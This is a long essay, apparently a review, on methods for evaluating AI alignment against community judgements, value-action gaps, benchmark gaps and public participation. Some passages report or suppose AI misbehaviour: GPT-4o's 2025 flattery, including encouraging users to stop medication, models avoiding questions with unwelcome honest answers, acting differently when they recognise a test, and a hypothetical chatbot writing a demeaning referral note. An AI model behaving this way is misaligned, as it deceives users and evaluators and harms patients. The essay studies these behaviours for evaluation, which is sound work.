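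The last reply is that developers are biased too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn of a "tyranny of creator values" if a few companies build powerful systems on their own terms. The commentary in AI Frontiers reproduces a chart in which GPT's answers to questions about values matched people's answers less closely the more their culture differed from that of the United States. Gabriel notes that companies and private industry produced the largest share of the 84 sets of ethical principles for AI in one survey, and that Africa and South and Central America were underrepresented. These are reasons to distrust the developer's labels as a neutral standard, but not to think that the town is right about Roma families. In this case, a company's rule against discrimination would protect those families when the town would not.

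Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, combined several of these ideas. They concede in their 2025 paper that a model built on crowd judgements will pick up prejudices the crowd shares. They appeal to Rawls's later work, in which a sound theory has to "work from both ends", using common opinion to correct abstract principles and principles of justice to correct common opinion. They tried this in two ways. For an improved version, Delphi+, they took queries that the original had got wrong in its public demonstration, many of them about social justice, and had crowdworkers label them as extra training data. The share of human rights statements that the model rejected fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. They also built a second system that checks Delphi's verdicts against ten moral rules, such as a rule against killing, and looks for the most consistent overall answer.

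These repairs are sensible, but they weaken one of Jiang and colleagues' reasons for learning from the crowd, which was that it reduces the role of researchers' own values. To correct the crowd, the researchers have to choose the principles and the extra cases. They are open about this in the rights test, where they assume that every group has every right in the Declaration. The assumption is easy to accept, and it means that they judged Delphi by something other than its agreement with the crowd.

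### How much should a pass change anyone's mind?

Agreement can be evidence of alignment even if none of the premises is perfectly true. What matters is whether aligned models pass the test more often than other models do. In symbols, a pass is evidence for alignment if

P(pass | aligned) > P(pass | not aligned)

and the ratio of the two probabilities gives its strength.

In a hypothetical population of 100 models, half are aligned in whichever sense the evaluator has chosen. On each test below, 80% of the aligned models pass. The tests differ only in how many unaligned models pass.

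| | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned models that pass** | 40 of 50 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| **Other models that pass** | 30 of 50 (60%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| **Chance that a model is aligned, before the test** | 50% | 50% |
| **The same, if it passes** | 40/70 = 57% | 40/45 = 89% |
| **The same, if it fails** | 10/30 = 33% | 10/55 = 18% |

Passing the weak test is little evidence that a model is aligned. It would take seven or eight passes on independent weak tests to provide as much evidence as one pass on the strong test, and tests that use the same community and the same kind of question aren't independent. Readers couldn't tell the two tests apart from a report that gave only good models' scores.

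A test can be weak because its cases are easy. Nearly every model will say that helping a friend is good, whatever it would do in a harder case. GPT-4 matched 79.5% of Delphi's crowdworker labels without being trained to, so a pass mark of 75% would not even separate a model built to follow those crowdworkers from one that wasn't. The most informative cases are those that a model with a particular fault would answer differently from a model without it. Some models also pass for reasons that have little to do with their values, such as having learned what evaluators want to hear.

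Passing can even be evidence that a model is not aligned. In this town, writing the landlord's advertisement counts as agreement with the community. Suppose that alignment means following fair principles, and that 5% of aligned models and 60% of the others would write it. Starting from even odds, the chance that a model is aligned falls to 5/65, or about 8%, if it writes the advertisement. If alignment instead means following the town's norms, the same reply raises the chance. An evaluator therefore has to decide which meaning applies before interpreting a score.

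The figures of 60% and 10% are the hardest to get in practice, because nobody has a collection of models known to be aligned or misaligned. But researchers can estimate them for particular faults. For example, they could train several models to give worse advice to one ethnic group, mix them with ordinary models, and count how many of the faulty ones pass the community's test. If most do, a pass is weak evidence that a new model lacks that fault.

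## Can a model match a community's judgements and still act against them?

In the earlier clinic example, patients don't want the chatbot to mention their weight unless they ask. An evaluator could check a model for this in three ways. She could show it a reply that mentions weight and ask how the patients would label it. She could ask it whether a clinic's chatbot should raise the subject. Or she could have a patient complain to it about a sore knee and see whether it tells him to lose ten kilos.

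The first check tests whether the model can predict the community's judgements, the second whether it gives those judgements as its own when asked, and the third whether it acts in line with them. An agreement score can come from any of the three, and a model can do well on the first two and badly on the third.

Predicting people's judgements doesn't require sympathy with them. A pollster can predict how people will vote without sharing their politics, and a fraudster needs to know what his victims find trustworthy. A model's success at predicting the patients' labels is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat the patients, because a model that would lecture them about weight could pass nearly as often as one that wouldn't.

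Good predictions can also be accidental. According to *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), language models' answers for different countries cluster near the middle of nearly every cultural scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, a model that answers 50 for every country is off by 2 points for a country that scores 52 and by 35 points for one that scores 85. The smaller error doesn't show that the model represents the first country better.

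Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, want a model's advice to reflect a person's priorities, and explicitly don't aim to predict that person's choices. The model's replies matched people's questionnaire answers better when the prompt named the two values most relevant to the question than when it contained the whole profile of 19. So a model can be given a person's full value profile and still use it poorly.

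### From stated values to actions

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, measured the gap between models' endorsement of values and a simple kind of action. They paired 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and religion, and tested 56 values in each setting, including loyalty, equality and social power. In one task, seven models rated how much they agreed with a value in a given setting. In the other, the models chose between two written actions, one that expressed the value and one that rejected it. The researchers averaged the answers over eight wordings of each task and made 7,392 comparisons per model, one for each value in each setting.

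The chosen action contradicted the stated value in 14% to 19% of comparisons. That sounds modest, but the models accepted most of the values, so a high rate of matches is easy to achieve. Shen and colleagues' main measure, F1, leaves out the cases in which a model accepted the value both times:

F1 = 2 × values rejected both times / (2 × values rejected both times + mismatches)

GPT-4o-mini scored 0.56 and GPT-3.5-turbo 0.18, where a perfect score is 1. These scores imply a kappa of roughly 0.5 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo, although their raw agreement is 85% and 81%. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it 1,385 times, and did the reverse only 36 times. It seems to have picked the action that expressed the value almost regardless of what it had stated.

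Some of the mismatches are debatable. One model disagreed with "social power" at work in India, then chose an action that began "I make decisions for my team, delegate tasks effectively". A person could dislike domination and still think that a team leader should delegate. A language model wrote the actions, and annotators with relevant cultural backgrounds judged 88% of a sample of 90 to be correct, so flawed actions probably account for part of the gap. Checking GPT-4o-mini's stated values would also be a worse guide to its choices in scenarios in the Philippines, where its F1 was 0.47, than in the United States, where it was 0.67.

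Choosing a written option is very different from giving advice. A follow-up, *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026), had models write the advice themselves. The models first stated whether each of ten values should be encouraged, discouraged or left neutral when advising a particular user, and then replied to that user. An automated judge (kappa of about 0.62 with human annotators) identified the values in the reply. On 500 scenarios, four models had average F1 scores between 0.44 and 0.48 for the match between their stated values and their replies, where random labels would score about 0.30. When the models reasoned step by step before replying, three of the scores fell by about 0.04 and Gemini 3 Flash's rose by 0.02.

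These scores probably exaggerate the conflict, because Rakshit and colleagues count a value as neutral when the reply never mentions it. A model that judges eight values worth encouraging but writes two practical sentences will leave out most of them without discouraging any. It would be more informative to count only replies that discouraged a value the model had judged worth encouraging.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, come closer to real action by having 20 models carry out the tasks they choose. They criticise *Alignment Revisited* (2025), an earlier comparison of stated and revealed preferences, for using only hypothetical situations, such as a runaway trolley under the model's control. In one of their experiments, a model saw two questions from the public, picked one and answered it. All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome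 to the person asking. The average effect was 310 Elo points, so a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time.

A community that values candour might approve every answer a model gives to a hard question, but the model could still avoid hard questions when it has a choice. If a patient asks a chatbot about both her diet and her prognosis, for example, it might write mostly about her diet. An ordinary evaluation would miss this, because it gives the model each question separately and scores the answer.

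### When the form of the question changes the answer

Even a model's stated values aren't very stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). A study that used only one format might therefore match a model to one country when another format would have put it closer to a different one.

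Indirect questions had the same problem. The researchers took cover letters for technology jobs, had GPT-4o rewrite each in two contrasting cultural tones (such as individualist and collectivist), and asked models which applicant they preferred. They then varied four things:

- whether the model rated the two letters together or separately
- whether it gave reasons before its rating
- whether the scale had four, five or six points
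- whether the prompt called it a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach

Each change significantly shifted the ratings on at least three of the six cultural dimensions. Changing the role may not be trivial, since a career coach could reasonably look for different things in a letter than a hiring manager does, but the number of points on the scale should hardly matter.

Mazeika and colleagues claimed that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues found a similar hierarchy when they gave GPT-4o a four-point scale with no neutral answer. With a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries came out equal. They conclude that such answers result largely from how researchers ask. However, the neutral answers don't prove that the model would treat the countries equally. If it were asked to divide a limited supply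 of vaccine, it would have to favour somebody, and the forced choices might then better predict what it would do.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) show that a neutral option also changes the size of the value-action gap. They compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the ranking implied by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2 when the model always had to choose. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers to the abstract questions, because only its firm preferences then counted. When models could stay neutral in the dilemmas too, many correlations fell to around zero or below because there were too few decisive answers to rank the values.

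Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring the model's choices closer to the ranking, and Claude models' choices consistently moved further from it. So the clinic would still need to check what its chatbot does, even after writing the patients' priorities into the prompt. An evaluator who relies on stated values should at least settle on the wording before seeing any results, as Khan and colleagues recommend, and report how much the score changes under other wordings.

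### What the benchmarks leave out

A deployed chatbot is also more than a model. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write its behaviour as a function of three things:

behaviour = f(model, scaffolding, context)

Scaffolding covers the prompt, memory, tools and user interface, and context covers the users, the task and any human oversight. In one example, two clinics use the same model. One gives users the model's first answer to a question about a drug interaction, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies first. The two chatbots behave differently, and no test of the model alone could distinguish them. This shows only that a model's score isn't enough to determine how a deployed system will behave, so the score can still be useful evidence.

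To find out what existing tests cover, two outside coders read the papers and documentation for 16 benchmarks and scored each from 0 to 2 on eight dimensions of interaction. A 2 meant the benchmark explicitly measured the dimension. The coders agreed closely (kappa of 0.87). They ran no new tests of models.

| Dimension | What it would mean at the clinic | Benchmarks scoring 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Handling vague requests | The chatbot asks for missing details | Rifts |
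| Steerability | The patient can influence how it reaches an answer | None |
| Support for checking | It helps the patient verify the answer | None |
| Memory within a conversation | It keeps track of what she said earlier | MT-Bench, CURATe, τ-bench, Common Ground |
| Shared understanding | It makes sure they mean the same thing | Rifts, Common Ground |
| Burden of repair | She doesn't do all the work of fixing misunderstandings | Common Ground |
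| Personalisation | It takes her own circumstances into account | CURATe |
| Realistic workflow | It follows the clinic's rules and procedures | τ-bench |

All 16 benchmarks scored 0 on support for checking. Only τ-bench, which tests models that use tools under a company's policies, scored 1 on steerability. Data from real users didn't guarantee realistic tests. WildBench draws on more than a million real conversations but scores one response at a time. Samiksha's raters in India also judged one answer to one question, so a community's involvement doesn't fill these gaps by itself.

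Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that a different set of dimensions would reveal different gaps. They ran a separate experiment, with 180 transcripts from three models in four setups, to see whether the missing dimensions matter. Instructions to help users check answers raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for doing so from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. GPT-4o's score stayed at 0.33 in every setup. A clinic that copied another's instructions but used a different model might therefore get none of the benefit.

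### Training on published labels

When a community publishes its labels, outsiders can check the results. Developers can also train models on the labels, which may be what the community wants. But once a model has trained on a label, that label can no longer be used to test it, because the model may have learned the answer to that case without learning anything that applies to other cases.

Tuning prompts on human answers can improve a model's score without changing the model. When Khan and colleagues prompted models to answer as people from particular countries, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from people's answers as people in different countries were from one another. Tuning the prompts on half of the questions and human answers lowered the ratio to 1.94.

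Repeatedly revising replies to score better with one automated judge may also stop making them better for people. Rakshit and colleagues rewrote GPT-4o's replies to match its stated values, using the same automated method to guide the rewriting and to score the result. The score rose from 0.45 to 0.54 after one round and 0.58 after two. Human raters who expressed a preference chose the rewritten reply over the original 68% of the time after one round and 65% after two. The study used only 60 scenarios, too few to read much into that drop, but there is no sign that people noticed the second improvement.

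Held-out cases, which the community labels but doesn't publish, help detect the problem. In an invented example, the patients label 1,000 replies and keep 200 of them secret. A model agrees with 76% of the labels in both sets before training. After training on the published labels, it agrees with 94% of those but only 78% of the secret ones. Nearly all of the 18-point gain was specific to the published cases, and the two-point gain on the 200 secret cases could easily be chance.

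The secret cases should include subjects that the published ones don't cover. Khan and colleagues grouped countries by six cultural dimensions and then tried to reproduce the groups from fewer. With one or two dimensions, the results were close to random for both models and people. How well a model matches a community's judgements on diet may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles grief.

Held-out labels from the original raters can also share the quirks of those raters' training labels. If those patients happened to like long replies, a model trained on their labels could learn to prefer long replies and do well on the held-out cases too. A fresh panel of patients from the same clinic would help reveal this.

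A secret test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each of which would agree with 78% of the patients' labels in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 83% on 200 cases by luck. The final version therefore needs to be tested with new cases as well as new people. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

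### Conversations, actions and diaries

Judging whole conversations is a stronger test because small failure rates add up. If a chatbot mentions weight unprompted in 3% of its replies, and the lapses are independent, it will do so at least once in 46% of conversations with 20 replies. Raters can't see other faults in a single reply. Advice to count calories may look harmless unless the rater has also read the patient's first message, in which she says she is recovering from an eating disorder.

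If a chatbot can act as well as talk, the patients should judge its actions. The evaluator could connect it to a test copy of the clinic's booking system and have it arrange a physiotherapy appointment for the sore knee. The chatbot might say nothing about weight to the patient but write "overweight, poorly motivated" in the referral letter. A panel of patients would fail it for this, but only if they saw the letter as well as the conversation.

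Problems that develop over weeks need a different method. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, asked 12 people who used language models as research assistants to keep "misalignment diaries" for the two weeks before a workshop. Whenever a response didn't fit the situation, the participants noted what they had wanted, what the model did, how they reacted and how it ended. In four workshops of about three hours each, they then discussed which values had been at stake.

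Many entries described plain errors, such as invented sources. Others described problems that would be hard to anticipate in a list of test cases. One participant asked for publications on movements against slavery and got mostly American material. Another asked about protecting distressed participants in her study and got an objection that her design left out people in a mental health crisis. A third found that prompting the model back and forth had taken longer than drawing the figure by hand would have. Rating single answers would miss this complaint because it concerns the whole exchange. Some people reworded their prompts or started again in a new session, while one had no interest in learning prompting tricks. A few reported no misalignment.

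The participants connected these episodes with research integrity, reliability, care for people and sustainability. One group noticed that reliability and sustainability could conflict. An evaluator could turn entries like these into new cases and criteria, and the workshops would be a good place for users to decide which episodes breached their values and which were ordinary mistakes.

The study was exploratory, and its diaries can't show how often a model fails. The 12 participants came from the researchers' academic networks, and they recorded failures without counting the conversations that went well. They also couldn't record invented sources that they never checked. To estimate a failure rate, an evaluator could have each participant save 20 randomly chosen conversations in addition to keeping the diary, and ask a panel of users to judge those conversations. If the panel found breaches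 in 24 of the 240, the rate would be 10%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points, or more if a few participants accounted for most of the breaches. Repeating the sampling after each change of model or prompt would show whether the behaviour persists.

Several participants thought that not using the model was a reasonable response to misalignment. People who give up on a chatbot are missing from its recent conversations, so a sample of those conversations will tend to make it look better than it is. The evaluator should also ask the patients who stopped using it why they did.

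## Who speaks for the community, and what limits participation?

Patients who gave up on the clinic's chatbot are not the only people missing from a sample of its users. A man who has never typed a word to it may wait longer on the phone because the clinic now employs fewer receptionists. In an invented clinic with 1,000 patients, the share who approve of the chatbot depends heavily on which of them the evaluator asks:

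| Who counts as the community | Patients who approve | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Current users | 540 of 600 | 90% |
| Everyone who has tried it, including 150 who gave up | 570 of 750 | 76% |
| All patients, including 250 who have never used it | 670 of 1,000 | 67% |

All three figures are accurate, but a clinic that publishes the first as "patient approval" leaves out the 400 patients who like the chatbot least.

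In August 2026, Jessica Dai, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a two-day meeting there on public feedback about AI. In *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026), her account of the meeting, she argues that the choice of whom to ask also affects which concerns seem important. *Experimental Publics*, a paper on events where members of the public try to make chatbots misbehave, connects this question to a 1920s argument between the journalist Walter Lippmann and the philosopher John Dewey. Lippmann doubted that ordinary citizens could master the details of policy, while Dewey thought that people find out what they have in common by discussing it. Asking a product's users is enough if an evaluator only wants ratings that improve it, but an evaluator who wants people to work out what the product is for also needs to include those who don't use it.

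### Users, bystanders and paid participants

Users know what they asked and whether the answer helped, but they have chosen to use the product. One speaker at the Berkeley meeting showed polls in which AI experts and users of Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. An evaluation that asks only users will therefore tend to produce a higher score.

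People affected by a system they don't use are harder to find because they don't appear in its usage logs. They may also have complaints they can't express by rating a chatbot's replies, such as an objection to a data centre near their home. Dai mentions national polls in which new data centres were about as unpopular as nuclear and coal plants, or more so. To include these people, an evaluator has to change the cases as well as the raters, perhaps by asking about the effects of the service instead of its answers.

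Paid study participants give the evaluator more control. Everyone can answer the same questions, and the evaluator can ask about motives and outcomes that don't appear in a chat log. But the task is less realistic, because participants are judging situations that someone else has given them. People without spare time or a reliable internet connection are also likely to be missing.

Pay also affects who takes part. According to Dai, a typical academic study offers up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states but can be significant money elsewhere. The people at the meeting weren't sure how this affects who signs up. A study that pays one rate worldwide might recruit people with few other options in one country and well-educated professionals in another, and researchers might then mistake the differences between these groups for cultural ones. Paying a decent local wage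 would reduce this problem, and it is fairer to the participants even if it doesn't change the score.

Polls share many of these weaknesses. Dai suggests reading no more than one significant figure into a poll, which would round both 76% and 84% approval to 80%. She thinks polls can still detect a general mood.

### People who come forward

An evaluator can wait for people to report problems instead of recruiting participants. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a permanent system for this. Anyone affected by a particular AI product, including relatives of its users, could report a bad experience. An administrator would combine the reports and act when a pattern emerged.

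One of their models is VAERS, the American database of suspected reactions to vaccines. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of the combined VAERS reports suggested that the raised risk was limited to younger men, which a single doctor with a few cases could not have established.

The weakness is that reporters choose themselves. The number of reports depends on two quantities, and the administrator sees only their product:

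reports = people harmed × share of them who report

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice to 20 of its 500 English-speaking users and 20 of its 100 Somali-speaking users, so the Somali speakers are five times as likely to get it. Ten of the English speakers report the advice, but only two of the Somali speakers do, because the reporting form is in English. Since 2% of each group's users filed a report, the chatbot seems to treat the two groups alike.

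An administrator can partly deal with this by assuming a limit on how much reporting rates differ. If no group is more than twice as likely to report harm as another, then a group that files more than twice as many reports per person must be suffering more harm. Dai and colleagues describe an algorithm that uses assumptions of this sort. It requires the assumption to be true, which it isn't here, because the English speakers were five times as likely to report. Translating the reporting form would help more than improving the formula.

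Social media posts work as informal reports, with similar biases. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 Reddit posts by 89,346 users from the three years to November 2025 in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and they tend to post about what seems new or stirs strong feelings. Posts about programming with ChatGPT declined over the period, probably because this use had become routine or programmers had moved to specialist forums. A test built from these posts would contain too many surprises and too little ordinary work.

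The same bias can make posts useful as an early warning. Posts about relying on ChatGPT for therapy or companionship began to rise soon after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024. OpenAI has reported that only 1.9% of messages concern companionship or social and emotional issues, so a random sample of messages would include few of them. The monitoring method in the Reddit study could have detected the rise by October 2024, about six months before the model's flattery of its users became a public controversy. However, the researchers ran it on old posts after the problem was widely known, and they don't claim to have proved that GPT-4o caused the rise. Posts also can't show how many users had the problem.

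### Organisations that speak for others

An advocacy organisation can represent people who would never answer a survey, but different organisations may give different answers on their behalf. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), one of the partners behind Samiksha, gives an example in *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*. A woman in India writes to a chatbot in a mixture of Hindi and English. Her husband sometimes hits her, and she wants to be safe without sending him to jail. The chatbot replies in English with a section of the domestic violence law.

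CIP gives two better replies. One, based on the experience of a helpline counsellor in New Delhi, asks the woman whether she would like to talk to someone and gives her the number of a confidential helpline. The other, based on the work of legal organisations in South India, explains that a court can order her husband not to hurt her, which is different from sending him to jail. If only one of these sources had supplied the reference answer, a chatbot that gave the other's advice might lose marks. Organisations also know most about the people who contact them, so they may know less about women who contact nobody because their husbands check their phones.

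Asking several organisations helps, as does asking each how it learned what its members want. A Kenyan project leader assumed that visually impaired people didn't farm, and learned that some did only by travelling to meet them.

### Can a small group tell us anything general?

Scientists often object that participatory studies are too small, subjective or unreliable to support general conclusions. Matias and Price (2025) reply to these objections in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, an article in the journal *PNAS*. They argue that people with direct experience of a system can improve the science itself, apart from any right they have to be heard. Price directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which applies statistics to human rights cases.

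Advocates of community evaluation argue that it can be useful even if its findings don't generalise. Their best example comes from Chicago, where members of the public read police records and found allegations of sexual assault that might otherwise have been counted as something less serious, such as an improper search, according to HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* (2025). A handful of such allegations is enough to show that the official categories are unreliable, though not how often they fail. *Testing LLMs in a sandbox isn’t responsible*, from CNTR, a centre at Brown University, similarly argues that the methods communities use to evaluate chatbots may not generalise, but can show where a particular use fails and whether a community should use a chatbot for it at all.

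A small group can establish that a fault exists, but its failure to report one is much weaker evidence that there is none. If a chatbot's fault affects 5% of patients, a random panel of 12 patients has a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of including no one affected.

Choosing a measure already involves judgement, which is the reply to the objection that community views are subjective. A health system might take falling costs as a sign that its patients are healthier, when costs are falling because patients have stopped seeing a doctor or missed screening tests. Patients and nurses are well placed to notice this. Their view is subjective because it comes from their own experience, but it exposes an error in a measure that looks objective.

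On reliability, HRDAG cites its work with the American Civil Liberties Union on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Pennsylvania officials used to assess families in the child welfare system. The two organizations found that the tool unfairly labeled certain families as high risk. According to a third party's notes on the article by Matias and Price, the tool was biased against Black families, and its original evaluation missed this because it relied on the AUC.

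Some invented numbers show how an AUC can hide such a bias. Each pair it compares has one family that really is high-risk and one that isn't, so with two equally common racial groups there are four equally common types of pair:

| High-risk family | Low-risk family | Pairs the tool ranks correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 90% |
| Black | White | 90% |
| White | White | 90% |
| White | Black | 60% |
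| **All pairs (the AUC)** | | **82.5%** |

The tool ranks a low-risk Black family above a high-risk white one 40% of the time, even though its overall AUC of 0.825 looks respectable. Families who felt that officials had singled them out would have had reason to ask for separate figures by race. But it isn't clear from HRDAG's summary how much the public contributed to the Allegheny finding, and a statistician could have thought of splitting the AUC without help. The Chicago case is better evidence because the public readers made the discovery themselves.

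These cases also come from people with a stake in the conclusion. In HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* (2025), one of the article's originators recalls hoping to show that human involvement doesn't weaken AI science and can greatly strengthen it. The examples show that involvement sometimes strengthens it. Learning how often would require also counting the projects in which public involvement added nothing or made the results worse.

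### Being heard in the room

Even when an evaluator recruits the right people, some of them may not be heard. Soni and colleagues, who developed the CALMA workshops, warn that group discussion can reproduce social inequalities and exclude people with little power. They suggest holding smaller sessions for people with particular experiences, and bringing in advocates or researchers to help centre marginalised views. The smaller sessions seem safer, because an advocate adds another confident speaker to the discussion.

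They also warn against treating a profession as a single group. Teachers in poorly funded schools may want different things from a history assistant than teachers in wealthy districts. If an evaluation includes only one teacher to represent the profession, whoever recruits that teacher has probably decided which of these concerns it will record.

### Consultation without power

*AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026) criticises participatory AI for usually starting too late. By the time minoritised communities are involved, others have already defined the problem and the criteria for success, which leaves the communities little room to change what the system is for. Patients at the clinic, for example, could spend months helping to make the chatbot more polite without being asked whether they would prefer the receptionists it replaced.

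*Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care* reports a randomised trial of ways to tell surgical patients about AI, and gives an unusually candid account of how little authority its public contributors had. Three people with relevant experience reviewed the materials and helped remove technical and promotional wording. After the main analysis, a public group helped interpret the findings. But the contributors had no shared authority over the trial's design, recruitment or choice of outcomes, and they didn't change the analysis plan.

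Their work presumably still gave patients clearer leaflets. But one of the trial's outcomes was anxiety, and an adviser who thought patients had good reason to be anxious could have improved the leaflet without being able to change what counted as success. Other studies should disclose who decided what as plainly as this one does, because readers may otherwise assume that "developed with patients" means patients were in charge.

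### Values change, and so do places

Labels also go out of date. The Reddit study closely examined 5,568 posts that asked for help with ChatGPT. In January 2023, 61% asked how to use it or wanted guidance, but by November 2025, 26% did. Over the same period, the share complaining that ChatGPT didn't work as expected rose from 17% to 32%. These are changes in expectations, and perhaps in who was posting, so they don't prove that anyone's values changed, but they suggest that a test from early 2023 would give too much weight to problems that users now raise less often.

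The obvious remedy is to collect new labels regularly. But if a clinic's old chatbot matched 80% of last year's labels and its new one matches 72% of this year's, the new chatbot may be worse or the patients may have changed. The clinic can find out by asking current patients to label the old chatbot's saved replies. If agreement on those replies has also fallen to 72%, the patients have probably changed. If it is still 80%, the new chatbot is probably worse.

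A similar difficulty arises because one model serves people in many countries. The participants in CALMA ran into this when they discussed a history assistant. One said that an American pupil who asks about the first president should obviously hear about George Washington, but was less sure how the assistant should treat a question about who invented printing. In another comment, a participant recalled learning at school that it was Gutenberg, and only later learning about earlier Chinese and Korean techniques. Only some answers should depend on where the user lives, and people may disagree about which ones.

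Methods for collecting local judgments are easier to reuse in other countries than the labels they produce. By CIP's count, the wider Samiksha project covers more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages, and there is interest in repeating it in Brazil, Uganda and Sri Lanka. A small version already run in Sri Lanka found major gaps in how models performed. The Indian helpline number would be useless to a woman in Brazil, but asking a local counsellor would still work. The developer of a worldwide model can therefore use local labels for local questions, but still needs a way to decide what to do when people in two places want different things from the same answer.

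### Control over what happens next

A community has power over an evaluation's result only if the result has consequences that others can't ignore. Matias and Price use "equipoise" for a situation in which people who disagree, or are unsure what to do, commit to a shared process and accept its outcome. A developer that won't say beforehand what would follow from a bad score hasn't made that commitment.

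The mildest consequence is a **published response**. The developer promises to answer each finding by a certain date, saying what it will change and why it rejects the rest. This takes little effort and lets outsiders judge the reasons, but the developer still decides what to change.

A **veto** is much stronger. For example, patients could have the right to stop their clinic from launching a chatbot until a panel approved it. With a small panel, the result depends partly on who happens to be picked. If 60% of patients approve of the chatbot, a random panel of 12 has about a one-in-three chance of falling short of a seven-vote majority. A panel of 100 has about a 3% chance of falling short of 51 votes. A veto also suits a single clinic better than a model with hundreds of millions of users, because it is hard to see which panel could fairly block the model for everyone.

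Buyers can make a community's approval a condition of purchase. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three model constitutions, and AI companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train models to follow one of them. Companies could refuse, but Frazier expects few would give up the business. Members of the public could submit a constitution if they collected 100,000 signatures.

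The proposal gives citizens a decision that would affect companies, but it limits their role in other ways. The council would select constitutions but not draft them, and companies could submit their own. Experts from government and industry would prepare the council's briefing. A government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would test how models behaved under each constitution. The council would therefore control the written criteria, while others would choose the test cases and judge whether a model meets those criteria.

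Finally, participants could keep a **right to withdraw their data**. In their paper on individual reports, Dai and colleagues argue that democratic consent must continue for as long as those in power govern, and that people must be able to revoke it. A developer can delete labels before training, but deleting them afterward won't remove what the model has learned from them. An agreement would therefore also need to cover future versions and stop the developer from advertising the community's approval after the community had withdrawn it.

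Who runs the evaluation affects all four. A developer can fix its own model quickly but can also withhold the findings. An outside body can publish its findings, but it can't fix the model and may run out of money. Dai and colleagues note that UberCheats, a browser extension once praised for auditing Uber, no longer exists. Independent evaluation may still be worth funding. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts on AI safeguards more than they trusted industry or the federal government. A client such as a hospital is in between. It can't rewrite an AI product that takes notes for doctors, but it can tell doctors when not to rely on it and press the supplier for changes.

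### Has a community's evaluation changed a model?

The clearest case of users changing a model was also the least organised. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, people posted examples of ChatGPT endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues suspect that likes and reposts on Twitter crudely combined users' reports. It also helped that the fault affected nearly everyone and made for funny posts.

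Reddit threads from about the same time described people whose long conversations with ChatGPT had apparently fed "spiritual delusions". National magazines covered them, but Dai and colleagues found no OpenAI blog post that explicitly addressed the problem when they wrote. The problem was probably harder to fix than the flattery. They think it also mattered that the Reddit and magazine stories described individual cases, which a company can more easily treat as exceptions.

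Organised efforts have had less visible effects on the systems they examined. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla used a browser extension called RegretsReporter to collect YouTube videos that people wished they hadn't watched. It found that YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people who didn't speak English were worst affected. YouTube commented publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything. FairFare, which collects pay data from rideshare drivers, led to legislation, which changed the law rather than a model. CIP mentions "signals" that AI companies find Samiksha's approach useful, but names no model that was changed because of it. OpenAI amended its specification after consulting the public, but it chose which amendments to make.

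No community in these cases set a test in advance and stopped a release because the model failed it. Such cases may exist without leaving a record, since a hospital that decides against a chatbot has no reason to publish the decision. In the public record, though, developers have responded faster to embarrassment than to formal participation.

### What participation costs

The cost of ratings alone is easy to estimate:

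cost = cases × raters per case × hours per rating × hourly pay

The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports that in simulations based on five real datasets, about 1,000 ratings were often enough to compare two models reliably. If each rating takes two minutes, 1,000 ratings would take about 33 hours and cost roughly $330 at $10 an hour or $670 at $20. Samiksha's health study paid 20 rupees per task. At that rate, 1,000 ratings would cost 20,000 rupees, or a little over $200, and the wider project's 100,000 evaluations would cost about 2 million rupees, excluding coordinators' pay.

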